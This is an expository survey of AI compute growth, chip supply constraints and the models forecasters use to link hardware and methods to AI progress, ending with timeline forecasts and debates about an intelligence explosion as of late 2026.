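The 4.6-fold figure has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, but that range covers only uncertainty about sales and the mix of equipment. In a check on the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real output was about half of what the calculation predicted. The growth rate wouldn't change if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but older chips have more mature software and may come closer to their predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so additions are growing more slowly than the total. The gain from the GB300 to Rubin is only about 2.2-fold.

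The September estimate concerns what users pay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) identified the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reached the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason for the slowdown is that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

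This rate reflects methods and business decisions as well as hardware. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, everything else, including smaller models, better kernels and lower profit margins, must together contribute a factor of nearly 9. The hardware share could be larger for agents. Epoch AI's prices imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. If an H200 costs the same as an H100, the GB300 does about five times as much agent work per dollar as the H200. Peak figures show a gain of only 2.3 times.

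The estimate also depends on how people measure prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists some weaknesses that Epoch AI acknowledges in its longer report: the data cover only three years, developers may train models specifically for the tests, and real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

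### Limits on further growth

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute, and this factor could stop growing soon. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A run that lasts d years must start d years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g a year, the run's effective compute is proportional to

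d × e^(−g·d)

which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4. The best duration is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If duration then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies could compensate by using more chips, if they can get them.

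Smaller transistors now contribute less to the speed of each new chip. Heffernan credits recent gains in speed mainly to matrix units, shorter numbers and specialised design. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes Blackwell with a refined version of the process it used for the H100. Much of Blackwell's extra speed comes from joining two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. With 16-bit numbers, the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but only about 1.3 times as fast per die.

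This approach depends on advanced packaging, which mounts the processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a densely wired base. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, not processor dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts a severe memory shortage. He expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the supply of machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest circuits. A memory shortage gives developers a reason to prefer methods that need little memory, such as DeepSeek's compressed caches.

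Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, and that the rental price of an H100 had risen about 30% since November. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says a shortage is likely soon, especially for agents that work with long texts.

Power use will keep rising if sales grow faster than efficiency. Computing power sold is growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, so each year's chips need almost 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Patel does not expect power to hold back growth in the US, but local opposition might. Opponents and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of US data centres in 2025, by one count cited in Hindustan Times. A gigawatt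 site also takes about two years to build.

Money may become scarce before electricity does. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on savings. The cost of training leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $43 billion on a run three years from now.

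### Growth rates and changes of method

These series don't show why their growth rates have held. Training compute may have grown fivefold a year because chips improved, investors liked the results, or each success made the next budget easier to justify, and each of these causes would end for a different reason. Epoch AI suggests that an earlier slowdown happened because training runs above about 10^22 operations required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, but says it is not confident in this explanation. When fitting the trend, it left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because they used most of their compute to play games against themselves. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

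Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which models generate much of their own training data. Researchers who once treated models trained this way as exceptions in a data series may have to treat them as normal.

The chip trends also depend on the method, because nearly all of them measure the speed of matrix multiplication with low-precision numbers. For a method that needed 64-bit numbers, the trend since the H100 would be downward, because Nvidia has reduced 64-bit speed on its main AI chips.

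## Forecasting models that link hardware to AI progress

Forecasters can extrapolate a growth rate without knowing what causes it, but to build a model they have to specify how chips and methods combine. That choice can matter as much as the growth rates. Forecasters have taken four main approaches.

| Type of model | How hardware and methods combine | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware threshold | AI arrives when compute passes a set amount, which better methods lower | The brain's computing power, chip prices, spending |
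| Effective compute | Compute is multiplied by a separate factor for better methods | Two growth rates |
| Feedback | AI speeds up research on both chips and methods | Research spending, share of tasks automated, delays |
| Limited experiments | Better methods come from researchers and from compute for experiments | How well one can replace the other |

### Computers as powerful as a brain

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s, and one H100 now runs at about 100 times that speed, but human-level AI didn't arrive when the hardware did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each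 predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would come in the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asked about training a brain instead of running one. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a network as capable as a human brain, then looked for the year in which

money spent × operations per dollar × gain from better methods ≥ operations required with 2020 methods

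The right-hand side was the hardest part to estimate. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, it has done about 10^24 by the age of 30. Counting all the nervous systems in evolutionary history gives about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between. Going from the lowest figure to the highest would take 24 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, or 14 years if methods also improve threefold a year. The range of possible dates would therefore be wide even if the trends were known perfectly.

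Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Its lowest anchor for the required compute was clearly too low, since Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much without producing a replacement for human workers. Cotra also assumed that better methods would halve the required compute every two to three years, while Ho and colleagues later estimated about eight months. Over six years, the faster rate would cut the required compute to roughly a hundredth of what Cotra's rate implies, though Whitfill's criticism of the eight-month estimate could close or even reverse this gap.

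Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the brain's operation count is a poor guide to a machine that works differently. Threshold models also treat all operations as equal, so they can't account for a method that needs few operations but runs slowly on GPUs. This means they can't represent a hardware lottery.

### Multiplying compute by better methods

Most later forecasts use effective compute, C × A, where C is physical compute and A is the gain from better methods. Forecasters usually estimate an annual growth factor for each and multiply the two. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 1.5-fold, effective compute grows sixfold.

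That history doesn't show that the two are independent. Suppose that A is proportional to C^0.29. When compute quadruples, A rises by a factor of 4^0.29, or 1.5, so effective compute again grows sixfold a year. An exponent of 0.29 is not far-fetched, because the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to LSTMs and Transformers imply about 0.39. The two models give different forecasts only when the growth of compute changes:

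| Growth of compute per year | Effective compute if methods improve independently | Effective compute if the gain depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 6× |
| 2.5× | 3.75× | 3.3× |
| None | 1.5× | No growth |

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute rises about 740-fold in five years in the first model and 370-fold in the second, a twofold gap. The gap widens if methods account for more of past progress. If methods had improved threefold a year while compute quadrupled, the same slowdown in compute growth would leave the two forecasts more than sixfold apart after five years.

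Forethought makes a similar comparison using Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2017 to 2025. With the compute that companies actually used, better methods gave a 21,400-fold gain, doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it would have come from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

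More compute may also make good methods easier to find. A method that gives a threefold gain in today's experiments might give a hundredfold gain in larger ones, where even a poor implementation would stand out. If so, progress in methods would slow when compute stopped growing, and forecasts that treat methods and compute as independent would be too optimistic.

Forethought also gives an opposing argument. If each scale of compute makes new methods possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found. Researchers who had 10^32 operations for a training run might find many methods that don't work at 10^27, and progress could then continue for some time without more chips. This is possible, but there is no data on undiscovered methods.

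The choice of model also affects policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and cites an estimate that methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, after five years a run under the cap could match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations using the old methods. If most of these gains depend on scale, the cap would work better than this suggests, and there would be less need to restrict research. But a plan that let training runs grow while trying to restrict new methods would work worse, because the larger runs would make those methods easier to discover.

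### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keep a compute requirement but also assume that AI can do some of the research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both divide hardware and software research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of the tasks and automating all of them. Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, closing the gap takes 3.4 years. If AI's help doubles the pace of progress in methods, so that they improve ninefold a year, it takes 2.4 years.

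*GATE* describes progress in hardware and software with two equations of the same form:

growth rate of H = θ_H · H^(−φ_H) · I_H^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S · S^(−φ_S) · I_S^(λ_S)

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of hardware can do, and S is the gain from better software. I is research spending, θ sets the overall pace, φ describes how much harder progress gets as the technology improves, and λ describes how much extra spending speeds progress up. If φ is 1 and λ is 0.5, research spending has to quadruple each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The feedback comes through the economy, as AI automates work, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for chips and research.

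*GATE* is a tool for comparing scenarios. Users choose the parameters and get paths for automation and economic growth, so there is no single forecast that could prove right or wrong. Hardware (H) and software (S) are linked only through money, since neither appears in the other's equation. A new kind of chip therefore can't change which method works best in the model. *GATE* acknowledges a related weakness, which is that its measure of effective compute misses how a method's value can vary with scale.

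It also measures training and inference in the same unit. In one of its examples, using 100 times as much compute to run a model is equivalent to using 10 times as much to train it. But training and writing long answers depend on different parts of a chip, so this ratio should vary from chip to chip.

AI could feed back into its own progress in three ways, which *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes by what AI improves:

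| What AI improves | Main delay | Chips that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including training methods and synthetic data | Training a new model, usually weeks or months | All suitable chips already in use |
| Chip technology | Designing and manufacturing a chip, usually two to three years | New chips only |
| Chip production | Building factories, usually several years | New chips only |

The software loop will probably be automated first because it has the shortest delays. But 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the evidence for the chip production loop is stronger. Doubling the number of chips doubles the compute for training and inference, whereas nobody knows how many better methods remain to be found. In the article's example, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of a person and earns $20 or even $200 an hour, which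 pays for more chips.

Delays limit how much feedback can speed up AI progress. Suppose each cycle doubles AI's abilities. If every cycle takes three months, abilities grow 16-fold a year, which is still exponential growth. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, the cycles last 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into six months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a cycle rapidly approaches zero. Training runs and chip factories take too long for that to happen, but growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger percentage gain than the last.

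Epoch AI's July 2026 report *The future of AI* describes a related limit. Even with millions of virtual researchers, some research steps have to happen one after another, which could delay a takeoff after AI has automated research.

### Installed chips as a reserve for new methods

*GATE* accounts for the fact that a software improvement makes every existing chip more useful, while a hardware improvement affects only chips that companies buy afterwards. Trend lines leave out this difference. A forecaster who expects a new method should therefore ask whether it runs well on chips already in use and, if not, how long suitable chips would take to arrive.

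A method that suits existing chips could run on the whole installed stock as soon as engineers had written the kernels and trained a model. If it needed a tenth of the compute, the immediate gain would equal two and a half years of growth in chip sales at 2.5-fold a year. The Transformer came close to this case because it ran well on GPUs that companies already had.

A method that needs a new chip is delayed until the chip is ready. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will take almost three years to go from the start of design to large-scale production, and a company is unlikely to start designing a chip for a method before the method has shown promise. Meanwhile, rivals would keep improving methods that run well on existing chips.

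How much this head start matters depends on how fast sales grow. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and companies retire few chips, chips less than a year old provide 60% of all computing power. A new type of chip that took over all production would provide half within about nine months. If sales grew only 20% a year, chips less than a year old would provide 17%, and the new type would need almost four years to reach half.

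A boom therefore makes it easier to replace one kind of hardware with another, even though companies own far more of the old kind than ever before. If growth slows, existing chips will remain a large share of the stock for longer, and the methods that suit them will keep their advantage for longer too. Hardware could then influence which methods win in the 2030s more than it does now. This calculation assumes that factories can switch to the new chip and that customers want it, so it gives the fastest possible change.

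### How far researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI systems replaced human researchers and their number grew a thousandfold, but the chips stayed the same, progress might speed up enormously or hardly at all. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

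F(K, L) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and F is the total research effort. The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling however much labour there is. The table shows the effect of adding labour when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

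| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 1 | 32× | no limit |

Methods then improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

where A is the quality of the methods, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and φ describes whether past discoveries help with new ones. When AI does the research, a higher A also means more AI researchers on the same chips, which increases L. If labour and compute are substitutes, this feedback becomes explosive when φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, F reaches its ceiling and the feedback becomes explosive only when φ alone is above 1. In that case human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

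Epoch AI researchers have argued that a lack of compute would soon stop a software explosion, based on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7 in US manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide. He argues that such estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubled, while AI could increase research labour by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also count workers without allowing for them becoming smarter or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

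Davidson adds that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so they need more compute as models grow. But the number of such experiments that the world's compute could support has fallen over the past ten years, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, and progress doesn't seem to have slowed. Davidson's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

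Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will use much more compute per employee. If salaries rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee would rise about 380-fold with a σ of 2.58 but only about threefold with a σ of 0.5.

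The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58 when compute is measured in operations, which makes the two strong substitutes. When compute is measured by the number of experiments as large as the company's training runs, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments would be almost perfect complements. The two results lead to opposite forecasts. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive.

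The data can't establish which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of that estimate's equation, so the equation's close fit to the data is weak evidence. The first estimate is also doubtful, because it depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the side of complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as similar.

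Anson Ho and Whitfill approach the question from another direction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimate the returns to research, which have to be above 1 for an explosion. Training methods at leading companies have improved about threefold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, giving compute two-thirds of the weight, the returns are

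1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This assumes that all inputs grow together. If only labour grows and σ is 1, labour's one-third share cuts the returns to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, have central values above 1, but these also fall below 1 after the same correction. Ho and Whitfill stress that all these inputs are uncertain, and the figures leave out the outside research that companies also benefit from.

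They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher achieves. Another test would be to check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Both would measure the disputed quantity more directly than salaries do, but the second would be reliable only with runs near the largest scale, which few organisations can afford.

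Later models add more limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates advances that make AI researchers cheaper to run from advances that let them do tasks only people could do before. Cheap AI labour helps little if people still have to do an essential task. But the second model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't resolve the dispute about σ.

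### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the best-known current model. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. It combines effective compute, feedback from automated research, and compute for experiments, which it treats as a slight complement to coding labour. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model.

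That version used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute full automation would need. But METR criticised this use of its data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one uncertain parameter, which controls whether the trend in task length accelerates, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

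*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and uplift at full automation at 20, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts full automation in May 2028. This simple calculation doesn't include hardware. After considering all their evidence, the three forecasters gave median dates for automated coding that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

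In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

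They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. The median date is February 2027 when they keep only the model runs that match the new estimate of the speed-up. Few runs predicted such a speed-up, so this date depends heavily on assumptions at the edge of the model's range. The dates are later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

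Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. If gains from better methods depended only on training compute, as in the C^0.29 example, progress could not have accelerated in this way. The finding doesn't rule out a shortage of compute for experiments, or a weaker dependence on scale. It is also hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report.

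Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved far from the median forecast of 2050 that Cotra gave in 2020. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but also that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

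Others doubt that research is close to automation. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

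The clearest disagreement about hardware came in a November 27 debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). Erdil said they differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected human-level AI to take another three decades.
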